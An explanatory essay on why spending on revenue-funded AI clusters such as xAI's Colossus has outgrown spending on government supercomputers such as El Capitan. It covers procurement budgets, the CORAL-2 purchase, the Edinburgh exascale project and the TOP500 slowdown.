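# Government-funded supercomputers and revenue-funded AI clusters: which kind of spending lasts?

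## Two ways of paying for the largest computers

A supercomputer is a machine made of thousands of processors that work together on one problem. Governments have bought most of the largest ones, for work such as climate modelling, nuclear weapons research and basic physics. An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips (processors designed for the matrix arithmetic on which AI models run) on one site, where a company trains or runs its models. Some studies call such a cluster an "AI supercomputer", whoever owns it. Supercomputers and AI clusters use much of the same kind of hardware, but their funding comes from different sources and under different rules.

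The US government paid about $600 million for El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. By March 2025 Colossus held 200,000 AI chips, and its hardware had cost an estimated $7 billion. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) give both prices in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They calculate that El Capitan, the largest public machine they knew of, had 22% of Colossus's computing performance.

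The money for El Capitan came from appropriations, which are sums a legislature grants to an agency, usually for one year. The agency has to justify the purchase, but it does not have to recover the cost from the machine's users.

A company that builds a cluster counts the cost as capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. It can pay for this first from its operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in before capex. What remains after capex is its free cash flow. A company with $100 billion of operating cash flow that spends $70 billion on data centres has a free cash flow of $30 billion. If it spends $120 billion instead, its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and it has to cover the difference by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling new shares.

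The companies that run data centres on the largest scale are called hyperscalers. The research institute Epoch AI counts five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. xAI was not one of the five, and a young company like it has to rely much more on investors and lenders. It can also let another company use its machine. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as the user of xAI's Colossus.

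A spending regime is the set of rules and funding sources that determines how much a buyer can spend on a computer and what makes that amount rise or fall. El Capitan and Colossus belong to different regimes.

### Spending and computing per dollar

A computer can be bigger than the last one because the buyer spent more, or because each dollar bought more. The relation is an identity, true by definition:

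computing power = dollars spent × computing power per dollar

Growth factors multiply in the same way. If spending doubles and each dollar buys half as much again, computing power triples.

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI machines, public and private together, grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year after inflation. Computing per dollar therefore grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and on a logarithmic scale spending supplied about 70% of the growth in performance. Performance doubled every nine months; if buyers had held their spending flat and relied on better chips alone, it would have doubled about every two and a half years. The source of the money therefore matters a great deal for forecasts, because most of this growth lasts only as long as somebody keeps raising the budget.

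Pilz and colleagues divide the 2.5-fold yearly growth in performance a second way, into a 1.6-fold rise in the number of chips and a 1.6-fold rise in performance per chip. The rise in performance per chip overstates the growth in performance per dollar, because the hardware cost per chip also rose, by about 1.2 times a year.

The identity also applies to individual machines. Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the leading machine in 2019 and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. The table compares it with its public and private successors, using performance and cost figures from Pilz and colleagues.

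| Comparison | Growth in computing power | Growth in spending | Growth in computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI machines, per year, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.3× |
| Summit to El Capitan, in total | 13× | 3× | 4× |
| Summit to Colossus, in total | 57× | 35× | 1.6× |

On these figures, El Capitan, the government's new machine, owes more of its growth to cheaper computing than to higher spending. Colossus's lead over El Capitan, by contrast, comes entirely from higher spending.

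The last row needs some care because national laboratories buy at a discount. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that Oak Ridge got close to 50% off its chips for Summit, and that industry has historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much per chip as the laboratories do. At commercial prices, Summit might have cost $300 million to $400 million. Spending would then have grown about 20-fold between Summit and Colossus and computing per dollar two- or threefold, so spending would still be the larger factor, but by a smaller margin.

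### Where the growth figures come from

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 501 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They found them through systematic web searches, company announcements, a database of notable AI models and the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers that relies on voluntary entries. To qualify, a system had to contain chips suited to AI work and reach at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. They fitted their trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. They used the owner's published price where there was one. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the latest known chip price, added allowances for servers and networking, and subtracted 15% for bulk purchase. The totals exclude buildings and power plants.

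The performance of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading government and university machines. (The figure for spending on all leading machines is also 1.9, but only by coincidence.) The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.022). Over the same period, companies' share of all the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% to about 80%.

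The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and coverage varies widely by owner, from about half of Meta's capacity to none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so most of the missing systems are probably private, and the true private share may well be above 80%. The growth rates are more vulnerable to gaps in the data. Pilz and colleagues found several large machines from 2017 and 2018 that lie well above the later trend, and they could not tell whether those machines remained the largest until 2021 or whether their records for the years between are incomplete. If the records are incomplete, the trend starts too low and the measured growth rate is too high.

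The cost estimates are even less certain. Pilz and colleagues expect the true cost to be within a factor of three of their figure in 90% of cases. For Colossus, that range runs from a little over $2 billion to about $21 billion. Even the low end is more than three times the price of El Capitan, so an error of that size would not eliminate the contrast between the two machines. The division of growth into 1.9 and 1.3 is less reliable, because it would change if the errors were larger for the later, mostly private machines than for the earlier public ones.

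Public computing kept growing, but it lost its lead because private computing grew faster. The performance of public machines grew 1.9 times a year, doubling every 13 months. Epoch AI estimates that the total installed power of public clusters grew 1.8 times a year, against 2.7 for private ones. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the performance of the fastest machine on the TOP500 grew only 1.45 times a year between 1994 and 2023, measured in the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulation needs. Some of the public growth in their data therefore reflects the general gain from chips built for AI, which government laboratories also buy.

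Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of its data and research, covers developments up to November 2026. Epoch AI still maintains the Pilz dataset, now called "GPU clusters", but its newer work relies on satellite images and building permits. According to Epoch AI, the record for the most computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3 times a year, and every record holder belongs to a company. Pilz and colleagues had projected that the leading machine in June 2026 would equal 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but Meta's Prometheus site had reached the equivalent of about 760,000 by the end of May. The largest site in late 2026, according to Epoch AI, is Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.475 million.

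The new series measures computers differently from the old one. Epoch AI rates chips at a different level of arithmetic precision, and it counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. Worldwide capacity has also grown more slowly than capacity at the record-holding sites. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.

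### The argument from the source of the money

One explanation for the gap between the sectors is that public money has a limit which corporate money lacks. As an argument it has three premises:

1. Agencies buy supercomputers from budgets that do not depend on what the machine earns.
2. Those budgets rise slowly, so spending on a single machine meets a ceiling.
3. Companies pay for AI clusters from corporate funds, and the size of those funds depends on revenue and on expectations of future revenue.

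Two rival conclusions follow:

- **A.** Spending on AI clusters can keep growing for longer than spending on supercomputers could.
- **B.** Spending on AI clusters can fall further than spending on supercomputers could.

The argument has no single classic statement. Its parts come from several authors, most of whom had another question in mind.

The fullest source for the first two premises is Reed, Gannon and Dongarra's *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022). All three are veterans of scientific computing, and Dongarra helps to run the TOP500. They call supercomputing at the highest level "endothermic", like a chemical reaction that absorbs heat, because it needs "regular infusions of non-revenue capital". They call the cloud and smartphone companies "exothermic" because those companies generate cash. Much of the cost that Reed and colleagues have in mind is the one-off engineering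 needed to develop each new generation of machine. Supercomputer makers sell too few machines to recover that cost, and the paper lists many that failed. In their view, a leading supercomputer now resembles a particle collider or a gravitational-wave detector, which governments fund for the science and no business would build for profit.

That supports the first premise, but a budget that does not depend on earnings still needs a justification. Reed and colleagues point out that the US has long justified its supercomputing by the need to maintain its nuclear stockpile, whereas Japan, which has no such mission, has to justify its machines by their benefits to the economy and society.

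On the second premise, they write that leading machines are increasingly too expensive for most government agencies, "at least under current funding envelopes". They compare a $500 million purchase every five years, an average of $100 million a year, with the billions that each cloud company was already spending annually in 2022. Pilz and colleagues likewise say that budgets for the government projects on the TOP500 rose only slowly.

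The evidence for an actual ceiling is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. Reed and colleagues put the price of each of the first three US exascale machines (computers capable of a billion billion calculations a second) at roughly $600 million. The three are El Capitan, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. Their matching prices are weak evidence of a ceiling because all three came out of the same Department of Energy initiative, which makes them closer to one budget decision than to three. $600 million is also three times what Summit cost, so any ceiling rose between one generation and the next.

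The limit on what governments will spend on a supercomputer could presumably move again for a strong enough reason. Reed said in a 2023 conference speech that he could see no scenario for a €50 billion supercomputer unless a core national security issue drove it, and that he was sure science never would (HPCwire, *ISC Keynote*, 2023). The limit he describes is a political judgement about what science is worth, so a different judgement would lift it.

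Dongarra, Reed and Gannon (2026) have since returned to the subject in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, where they write that AI data centres dwarf the fastest machines on the TOP500 and that the gap widens each year. Scientific computing used to steer the industry by buying the first and largest examples of new technology, and they think it can no longer do so, "especially under current procurement models". Reed (2026), in *HPC In An AI World*, adds that AI investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars is a challenge for even the largest governments. They worry about the loss of influence over chip design, but they take the companies' spending as a fact to adapt to and do not ask how long it will last.

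The main source for the third premise is Pilz and colleagues, who describe a reinforcing cycle in which investment pays for better machines, the machines produce more capable AI, and the AI attracts users and further investment. Government agencies have no such cycle, because a successful supercomputer does not by itself increase the next appropriation.

But corporate money has its own limits. AIwire's *Five Big Questions for HPC-AI in 2025* (2025) tried to estimate one from Meta's plan, announced in April 2024, to spend $35 billion to $40 billion a year on capex. Excluding a share for purposes other than AI, that came to about $10 for each of Meta's 3.2 billion users, which the company might hope to recover as extra profit. To justify spending more, Meta would need either more users, and few are left to find, or more profit from each. AIwire concluded that hyperscale spending was "still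 groping for its ceiling". The calculation is crude because it compares one year's spending with one year's profit, although the equipment lasts for several years. But it correctly bases the limit on expected profit, and that expectation can change within a quarter.

A second limit is the size of the company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a cluster and training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be among the largest corporate investments ever, a case of "betting the company". It compares this with the $20 billion to $30 billion a year that firms such as Exxon and the chipmaker TSMC spend on capex. AI companies now spend far more than that, with the industry's capex approaching $1 trillion a year by 2026 according to Epoch AI, but the risk remains. A company that overpays for a cluster on this scale may not survive, whereas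 an agency that overpays for a supercomputer faces a year of hard questions from a legislative committee.

Both conclusions depend on the third premise. If revenue follows computing power, each cluster helps to pay for a larger one, and spending can rise well past the point where a government agency would have had to stop. If revenue disappoints, companies have less to spend on the next cluster and no government appropriation to make up the difference. Both conclusions could prove right, since spending could climb for many years and then fall a long way. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine of 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware if the current trend continues, which they say will happen only if AI applications deliver enough economic value to justify the investment.

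## How an agency's budget limits the size of a supercomputer

One purchase, CORAL-2, is enough to check the premise that agencies buy supercomputers from budgets that do not depend on the machines' revenue. In April 2018 the US Department of Energy invited bids for at least two exascale computers. CORAL stands for the Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore, three national laboratories that had agreed to buy their largest machines together. The purchase produced Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore.

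### One purchase, step by step

An agency first has to show that it needs a machine for its mission. In 2018, two parts of the Department of Energy had such a need: the Office of Science, which runs laboratories for civilian research, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The department's *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018) lists cancer research, new materials and nuclear security among the likely uses. It also presents the purchase as a matter of national standing, because other countries were challenging the American lead in computing. China then had the two fastest computers, and the fastest American one ranked fifth, according to Physics Today's *DOE steps further toward exascale computing* (2018).

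The laboratories time their purchases by the age of their existing machines. The Department of Energy's *CORAL Update for ASCAC* (2014) explains why they began to buy together. Argonne had accepted its leading machine in December 2012 and Oak Ridge had accepted Titan in May 2013, so both wanted successors in 2017 or 2018, as did Livermore. Buying jointly meant that suppliers had fewer sets of requirements to respond to and that the laboratories could pool their money for research and development. This first round led to Summit at Oak Ridge and Sierra at Livermore. CORAL-2 was the second round.

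Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, and Congress decides what to appropriate. Paying for a large machine takes several years, so the Department of Energy has to start buying before Congress has granted all the money. It valued the CORAL-2 procurement at up to $1.8 billion but warned that future amounts were "subject to congressional appropriations".

The department then issued a request for proposals from suppliers, with a price range of $400 million to $600 million per machine. *Bidders Off And Running After $1.8 Billion DOE Exascale Super Deals*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, describes the terms. Oak Ridge and Livermore had $800 million to $1.2 billion to spend between them, and Argonne could have a third machine if the department found the funding. No third machine followed, and Argonne's exascale computer, Aurora, came from an older contract.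 Each machine in the request had to reach at least 1.3 exaflops, 30% above the exascale threshold, and run the laboratories' scientific programs about 50 times faster than Summit and Sierra.

The price range was set before the design, and bidders had to offer systems that the laboratories could scale up or down, with memory, storage and networks to suit different budgets. The laboratories were in effect asking how much computer they could get for about $500 million. *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*, a later article in The Next Platform, describes this as the usual approach of governments and universities, whereas cloud companies look for the most computing per dollar.

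The NNSA signed a $600 million contract with Cray for El Capitan in August 2019, at the top of the price range (Department of Energy, *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer*, 2019). Contracts of this kind usually fix the price. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *OLCF-6 Draft Non-Recurring Engineering Subcontract* (2024), which covers engineering work on Frontier's successor, leaves a blank for a "total fixed price" and provides for incremental funding, in which the laboratory commits money in instalments as it becomes available. Another clause limits what the laboratory owes in the meantime. The supplier therefore carries some of the risk that Congress will change its mind about the funding.

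The supplier also has to finance the hardware, because it buys the parts and installs the machine but gets most of its money only after the laboratory has tested and accepted the system. The Next Platform's 2018 article *HPC Provides Big Bang, But Needs Big Bucks, Too* said that only a few experienced companies had enough cash to do this for an exascale system. The wait can be long. The NNSA expected delivery of El Capitan in late 2022, but the machine did not reach the top of the TOP500 until November 2024.

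A few years after accepting a machine, a laboratory begins the cycle again. Oak Ridge deployed Frontier in 2021 and asked for bids on a successor in July 2024, giving suppliers six weeks to reply (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2024). The successor, Discovery, should arrive in 2027 or early 2028. A laboratory on this schedule makes one large spending decision about every five or six years, and once it has signed the contract, it has little room to buy more if computing turns out to be more valuable than it expected.

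### What else the budget has to pay for

The Department of Energy funds its civilian machines through Advanced Scientific Computing Research, a programme in its Office of Science. For fiscal 2023, the first year in which researchers had full use of Frontier, the department asked Congress for $1,068.7 million for the programme, according to its *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification*. Congress granted $1,068.0 million. A $600 million machine would have taken 56% of that year's money.

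The programme could not have spent 56% on one machine, because it has many other duties. The table shows how it divides its money, using figures from the Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2026, granted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Research in mathematics, computer science and new technologies | 332.6 | 322.6 |
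| Oak Ridge computing centre (Frontier) | 275.0 | 265.0 |
| Argonne computing centre (Aurora) | 238.0 | 225.0 |
| Berkeley computing centre (Perlmutter) | 154.3 | 151.0 |
| New facility for scientific data | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Research network and shared infrastructure | 100.4 | 108.8 |
| **Total** | **1,116.3** | **1,104.4** |

Each centre's budget line pays for power, floor space, maintenance, user support and staff as well as computers. Across the programme, the money supports almost 2,000 scientists, students and technicians. It also has to cover two generations of machines at once, because Oak Ridge must run Frontier while it prepares for Discovery.

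Leasing lets an agency fit a supercomputer into its annual budget. The budget documents list lease payments among the centres' running costs, and Oak Ridge attached a draft lease to its 2024 request for proposals. The programme's entire allowance for capital equipment in 2026 was $5 million, so it cannot be buying its supercomputers outright in the year they arrive. A $600 million machine leased over five years would cost $120 million a year, excluding interest. That is 44% of the Oak Ridge centre's 2026 budget, so the centre could afford one such machine but not two. Colossus, at an estimated $7 billion, would cost $1.4 billion a year on the same terms. Even if the programme closed every other centre and ended all its research grants, it would still be about $300 million a year short.

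The total rose 10% in five years, from $1,015.0 million in fiscal 2021 to $1,116.3 million in fiscal 2026, which is less than inflation. It fell for part of that period, from $1,068.0 million in 2023 to $1,036.2 million in 2025. These figures are good evidence that this programme has a procurement ceiling, meaning the most an agency can pay for one machine given its budget and its other duties. They are not evidence of a ceiling for the US government as a whole.

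The NNSA, which has far more money than this programme, paid for El Capitan. The 2027 request would give the NNSA $32.8 billion, 12% more than the year before, and the rest of the department $21.1 billion, a cut of 11%, according to Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). El Capitan's full price is less than 2% of that $32.8 billion. The NNSA had a smaller budget in 2019, and most of its money goes to warheads and the plants that make them, so it could not have ordered ten such machines. But its budget was still many times larger than the computing programme's, and it paid about the same for El Capitan as the Office of Science paid for Frontier, so a shortage of money cannot be the only thing that limited the price. The two agencies had bought through one request for proposals, with a single price range that reflected what both could justify.

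### Price, power and the supplier's losses

An agency's budget limits the size of a public supercomputer, but so do the electrical power available to the laboratory and how much the supplier is willing to lose.

CORAL-2 limited each machine to 40 megawatts, and the laboratories said they would prefer 20 to 30. The Next Platform explained that 40 megawatts was the most the laboratories could deliver to a single computer and about the most they could afford. A few years earlier, projections for Aurora had run as high as 200 megawatts, and in April 2018 Physics Today still reported an expected 45 to 60.

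The power limit is partly a budget limit. A 40-megawatt machine that runs all year uses about 350 million kilowatt-hours. At an illustrative price of six cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $21 million a year, or a little over $100 million in five years. The five-year total is only about a sixth of the price of the computer.

For Frontier and El Capitan, the price cap seems to have mattered more than the power limit. Both machines cost about $600 million, the most that the request for proposals allowed. Neither needed all the power available. Frontier draws about 25 megawatts on the TOP500's benchmark, and El Capitan draws about 30. The previous generation followed the same pattern. Summit's designers planned for 10 megawatts and the machine ended up at 15, but its price did not change. The Next Platform noted that the budgets for Summit and Sierra had been fixed four years earlier and that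 memory, storage and graphics chips had all become more expensive since then, so the suppliers had to absorb the difference.

Suppliers often accept such terms. The Next Platform calls these machines research and development projects that are "breakeven at best" for the companies that build them. A supplier may hope to sell the technology elsewhere later or want the prestige. Its losses let a laboratory have a larger machine than the budget would otherwise buy, as long as the supplier is willing to bear them.

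IBM reached that point with Blue Waters, a machine for the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. IBM had agreed to build it from its new Power 775 servers but withdrew before finishing. Cray then supplied a different machine under the same name for $188 million. The Next Platform puts the cost of IBM's version at $1.5 billion. That figure probably overstates what IBM stood to lose, because the publication's earlier article says its price for such a system is the list price of a fully equipped cluster, and no laboratory pays list price. Even at an 80% discount, IBM's design would have cost $300 million, well above what the centre paid Cray. The centre could not raise its budget to cover that, so it had to take a cheaper design.

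Intel stayed with Aurora through three designs and took the loss. The original, due in 2018, was planned at 0.18 exaflops, and the second, due in 2021, at 1 exaflops. The machine Argonne received in 2023 had almost 2. Intel wrote off $300 million on what The Next Platform describes as a $500 million deal. The publication treats the write-off as a price cut, which would make Aurora by far the cheapest of the exascale machines per calculation. A write-off records what the supplier expects to lose, so it doesn't by itself prove that the customer paid less. But if the department did pay only about $200 million, the apparently matching prices of the three American exascale machines are even weaker evidence of a common ceiling. Aurora's size would then depend more on Intel's delays and its ability to absorb the loss than on any government decision.

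These favours may become rarer. The Next Platform expects $200 million to buy much less high-precision arithmetic in the coming machines than it did in El Capitan, partly because AI companies have driven up the price of chips. A laboratory with a fixed budget now has to compete for parts with buyers who can pay more.

### Why a busy machine does not pay for its successor

Researchers compete for time on Frontier and Aurora, the supercomputers at the Oak Ridge and Argonne centres, by submitting proposals that reviewers judge on merit. In the main 2025 competition, researchers asked for three times as much time as the two centres had available, and in a second competition they asked for five times as much. At the Berkeley centre, requests are 3 to 10 times capacity every year. These figures come from the Department of Energy's budget request for 2027, which would cut the combined budget of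 the Oak Ridge and Argonne centres from $513 million to $490 million.

A company whose customers wanted five times what it could supply would raise its prices or borrow against expected sales to build more, but a laboratory can do neither. A simulation that leads to a better aircraft engine or a safer reactor may be worth a great deal, but the gain goes to the engine maker or the public, and Oak Ridge receives none of it to fund a larger computer. The laboratory can only cite the long queue in the next budget round, where it competes with every other claim on public money.

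That argument carries some weight. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* gives $430 million for the two centres in fiscal 2023, so their budget had grown by 19% by 2026, faster than the programme as a whole. The queue also overstates the need, because people ask for more when they do not have to pay. Still, a 19% increase in three years is very small compared with a queue several times the size of the supply. This evidence supports the premise that what a supercomputer produces affects its owner's budget only weakly, and only through politics.

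### How a national goal raises the ceiling

Politics can also change the budget sharply in a short time. In November 2014 the department announced $325 million for Summit and Sierra together (R&D World, *Department of Energy Awards $425 Million in Next-gen Supercomputing Technologies*, 2014). Less than five years later it was committing $600 million to each of their successors, or 3.7 times as much for the pair. Summit's scientific output could not have justified the increase, since Summit was not yet complete when the department asked for bids on the new machines. The budget rose because the United States now wanted exascale computers and did not want to fall behind China.

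Nuclear weapons had provided an earlier goal of this kind. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, and its weapons laboratories turned to simulation to check that the ageing stockpile would still work. In the years that followed, the department's Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative spent billions of dollars on this work, including a series of computers and research at the companies that made them. In 2023 dollars, The Next Platform puts the Cray X-MP/48 of 1986 at $46 million and ASCI Red, the initiative's first large machine, at $72 million in 1997. A national goal can therefore enlarge a programme without making its biggest machine much more expensive.

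The budget ceiling for government supercomputers has risen in steps, and slowly on average. The first Cray-1A, in 1977, cost $36.8 million in 2023 dollars. El Capitan cost $600 million, about 16 times as much, which is an increase of roughly 6% a year above inflation. The cost of the leading AI machines has grown by 90% a year since 2019.

Money for a national goal also runs out when the goal is met. The Office of Science put $438.9 million into its exascale effort in fiscal 2021 but asked for $227.0 million in 2023, when Frontier was running and Aurora was on its way. The wider programme's total budget did not fall with it, because the department moved to increase spending on research and other priorities.

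AI is now the national goal. For fiscal 2027, the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by 13% while spending $1.2 billion on AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). That is more than the annual budget of the computing research programme, and it is not the full price of the machines, because the department is sharing them with companies. All of the money would come from funds Congress had already granted for hydrogen projects, which the administration wanted to move to a new Office of AI and Quantum.

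The money may not arrive. The House of Representatives left the new office unfunded in its spending bill, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the White House promised the $5 billion in July 2026, and that its senior science adviser told Congress on the same occasion that total federal research funding would probably fall in 2027. An agency with political backing can exceed its usual budget limit, but the money often comes from another part of the government, which also has defenders in the legislature.

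### The Edinburgh machine

Governments can also withdraw funding they have promised. In October 2023 the British government, then Conservative, chose the University of Edinburgh as the site of the country's first exascale computer, a project worth about £800 million. Labour won the election of July 2024 and cancelled the project the following month. Labour ministers argued that the Conservatives had promised the money without setting it aside. In June 2025 the Labour government revived the project with up to £750 million.

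The change came from a new government and its spending review, while the scientific case for the machine stayed the same in all three years. An American laboratory has some protection against this kind of reversal once it has signed a contract, because suppliers have begun to order parts and cancelling costs money. At Edinburgh, the government stopped the project before it had ordered the computer, so cancelling cost little.

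The revived project is going ahead, but slowly. Builders completed the frame of its new home in September 2026, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. In June 2026 the government had also announced £750 million for a national AI supercomputer as part of a plan for AI hardware. Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) reported the money as a new allocation. The Edinburgh computer was still out to tender that autumn. EPCC (2026) said in its newsletter that it expected to open the service in the first quarter of 2028, more than four years after the government first chose the site.

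## Whether budgets explain the slowdown in supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the fastest supercomputers since 1993 by how many calculations per second they reach on Linpack, a test program that solves a large set of linear equations.

The TOP500 list shows that improvement in supercomputers slowed a lot. Erich Strohmaier, who co-founded the list, attributes the slowdown to chips and says public budgets delayed it among the largest machines. His account does not support the premise that public budgets rise slowly and so limit each machine.

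### The breaks of 2008 and 2013

In a June 2019 talk reported by The Next Platform, Strohmaier said that performance on the list had grown at a steady exponential rate for 15 years. In June 2008 the machine in 500th place fell slightly below that trend, and the bottom of the list has improved more slowly since. The combined performance of all 500 machines kept growing at the old rate until June 2013, when its growth slowed in the same way.

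*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) measured the slowdown. Performance grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008, and after that the 500th machine improved by a factor of 1.55 a year. Over 11 years, the old rate raises performance about a thousandfold and the new rate about a hundredfold.

Owners also began to keep their machines longer. Between 2008 and 2013, the average age of a system on the TOP500 list doubled from 7.6 months to more than 15. Feldman (2017) found in *TOP500 Meanderings*, an article on the list's website, that the average time a system spent on the list had tripled since 2008.

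The fastest machines are harder to judge because their performance rises in steps. According to *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, it doubled every year from 2002 to 2009 and every 2.3 years in the following decade. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai, 2020) compared the leaders with a projection that started from the winner in 1993 and doubled every 18 months. Every leader from 1997 to 2018 was above that projection. The two findings are compatible because the leaders had built up a large margin during the years of fast growth, and the later slowdown had not yet erased it.

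### The end of Dennard scaling

Strohmaier attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors need proportionally less power. The rule, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, let chipmakers fit more transistors on a chip of a given size and raise its clock speed with each generation without increasing its power use. It broke down between 2005 and 2007, when transistors became so small that they leaked current and chips overheated. Clock speeds have barely risen since.

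Transistors kept shrinking, and chipmakers used the extra ones to put more cores (separate processing units) on each chip. This helps less than raising the clock speed, because doubling the clock speed makes a program run twice as fast, while doubling the cores does so only if the work divides cleanly between them.

The timing supports Strohmaier. Performance at the bottom of the list began growing more slowly soon after Dennard scaling ended. He called the change "a real clean break" between two steady rates, which fits a single change in technology better than gradually tightening budgets.

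However, Strohmaier's own earlier paper complicates this explanation. He and his colleagues split the growth in supercomputer performance into the number of processors in a machine and the performance of each processor, using new systems without accelerators such as graphics chips.

| Growth factor per year | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the list | 1.91 | 1.55 |
| Processors per machine | 1.29 | 1.07 |
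| Performance per processor | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Performance per processor grew as fast after 2008 as before, because additional cores made up for the stagnant speed of each core. But growth in the number of processors fell from 29% a year to 7%. Taken alone, this slower growth looks like a budget problem.

The two accounts fit together if each processor became more expensive to own. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that a computer draws more power when the number of operations rises faster than the energy needed for each one falls. Its owner then has to pay for the extra electricity and for equipment to deliver it and remove the heat. Feldman put the largest power draw on the list at about 2 megawatts in 2007 and almost 18 in 2017. A centre that has used up its building's power supply has to build a new one, wait for more efficient chips or rent computing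 elsewhere.

On this reading, a buyer with a fixed budget could afford fewer extra processors even though each was better than the last. That is plausible, but the TOP500 data don't include costs, so they can't show how much of the drop from 29% to 7% came from costlier processors and how much from budgets that had stopped growing. Users have asked the editors to add costs, and Strohmaier and colleagues replied that such data would first need a precise and consistent definition.

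### Why the largest machines slowed later

Most machines near the bottom of the list belonged to companies that watched price and performance closely. When new processors offered a smaller gain than usual, these companies either kept their old computers or bought less powerful new ones than they otherwise would have.

According to Strohmaier, national laboratories and other public centres had fairly stable annual budgets, so when a new machine would not have been enough of an improvement, they saved for an extra year or two and bought a bigger one.

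Waiting longer between machines can make up for slower gains in computing per dollar, but only for a while. Suppose, with invented figures, that a centre can spend $100 million a year on hardware and replaces its machine every four years, at $400 million each time. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, each machine is four times as fast as the one before. If it doubles only every three years, the next machine on that schedule is just 2.5 times as fast. If the centre waits a fifth year, it has $500 million and better chips to choose from, and it gets a fourfold improvement again. But the machine after that, also bought for $500 million after five years, is only 3.2 times as fast. To get another fourfold improvement, the centre would have to wait longer still.

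By 2013 even the large centres could not always stretch the replacement cycle further. One reason The Next Platform gives is that, besides processor speed, researchers working with large amounts of data wanted more memory and faster networks and storage, which an old machine could not provide. Switching to graphics chips had probably filled part of the gap as well, but a centre can do that only once.

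The part about saving is Strohmaier's conjecture about how centres behaved, and the report of his talk contains no budget figures. The conjecture does explain why public machines kept growing for five years after the mostly commercial machines at the bottom of the list had slowed, and why a rising share of the list's total performance came from a few systems at the top. This pattern counts against the budget-ceiling argument, because public machines should have slowed first if a shortage of public money had caused the slowdown.

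The early slowdown among commercial buyers also shows that private ownership was not enough to keep supercomputers growing at their earlier pace. A manufacturer that runs simulations on a supercomputer has no reason to keep doubling the machine's size unless the extra simulations pay for themselves. An AI company can hope to sell what a larger cluster produces, which distinguishes its spending more than private ownership does.

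### Slower chips and flat budgets

If spending is flat, supercomputer performance grows more slowly as soon as growth in computing per dollar slows. Spending that rises fast enough would offset this slowdown, so it wouldn't be visible from performance alone.

To bring growth on the list from 1.55 times a year back to 1.91, buyers would have had to increase their spending by roughly 23% a year on top of any increases they were already making, which compounds to a tenfold increase over 11 years. In 2017, as Feldman reported, the market analysts at Hyperion expected sales of servers for scientific computing to grow by only 5.8% a year, down from the 7.3% they had forecast in 2012.

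The step from Summit to El Capitan shows how a larger budget can speed up growth in performance. El Capitan cost three times as much as Summit, and performance on the Linpack benchmark rose from 148.6 petaflops (million billion calculations a second) to 1,809 in about six and a half years, or 48% a year. If the budget had stayed at Summit's level, growth would have been about 24% a year, on the simple assumption that performance is proportional to cost.

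AI companies have done the same on a far larger scale. Pilz and colleagues found that spending on the leading AI machines nearly doubled every year. Chips have improved more slowly for these companies too, but they have made up for it by spending more.

Prickett Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, writes that supercomputers no longer double in performance every two years and that this is "a budgetary thing much more than it is a technology thing". In 2019 The Next Platform, which he co-founded, blamed budgets and technology equally for the slowdown. The machines on the Top500 list then had a combined performance of 1.56 exaflops, and would have had about 4 exaflops if the old trend had continued.

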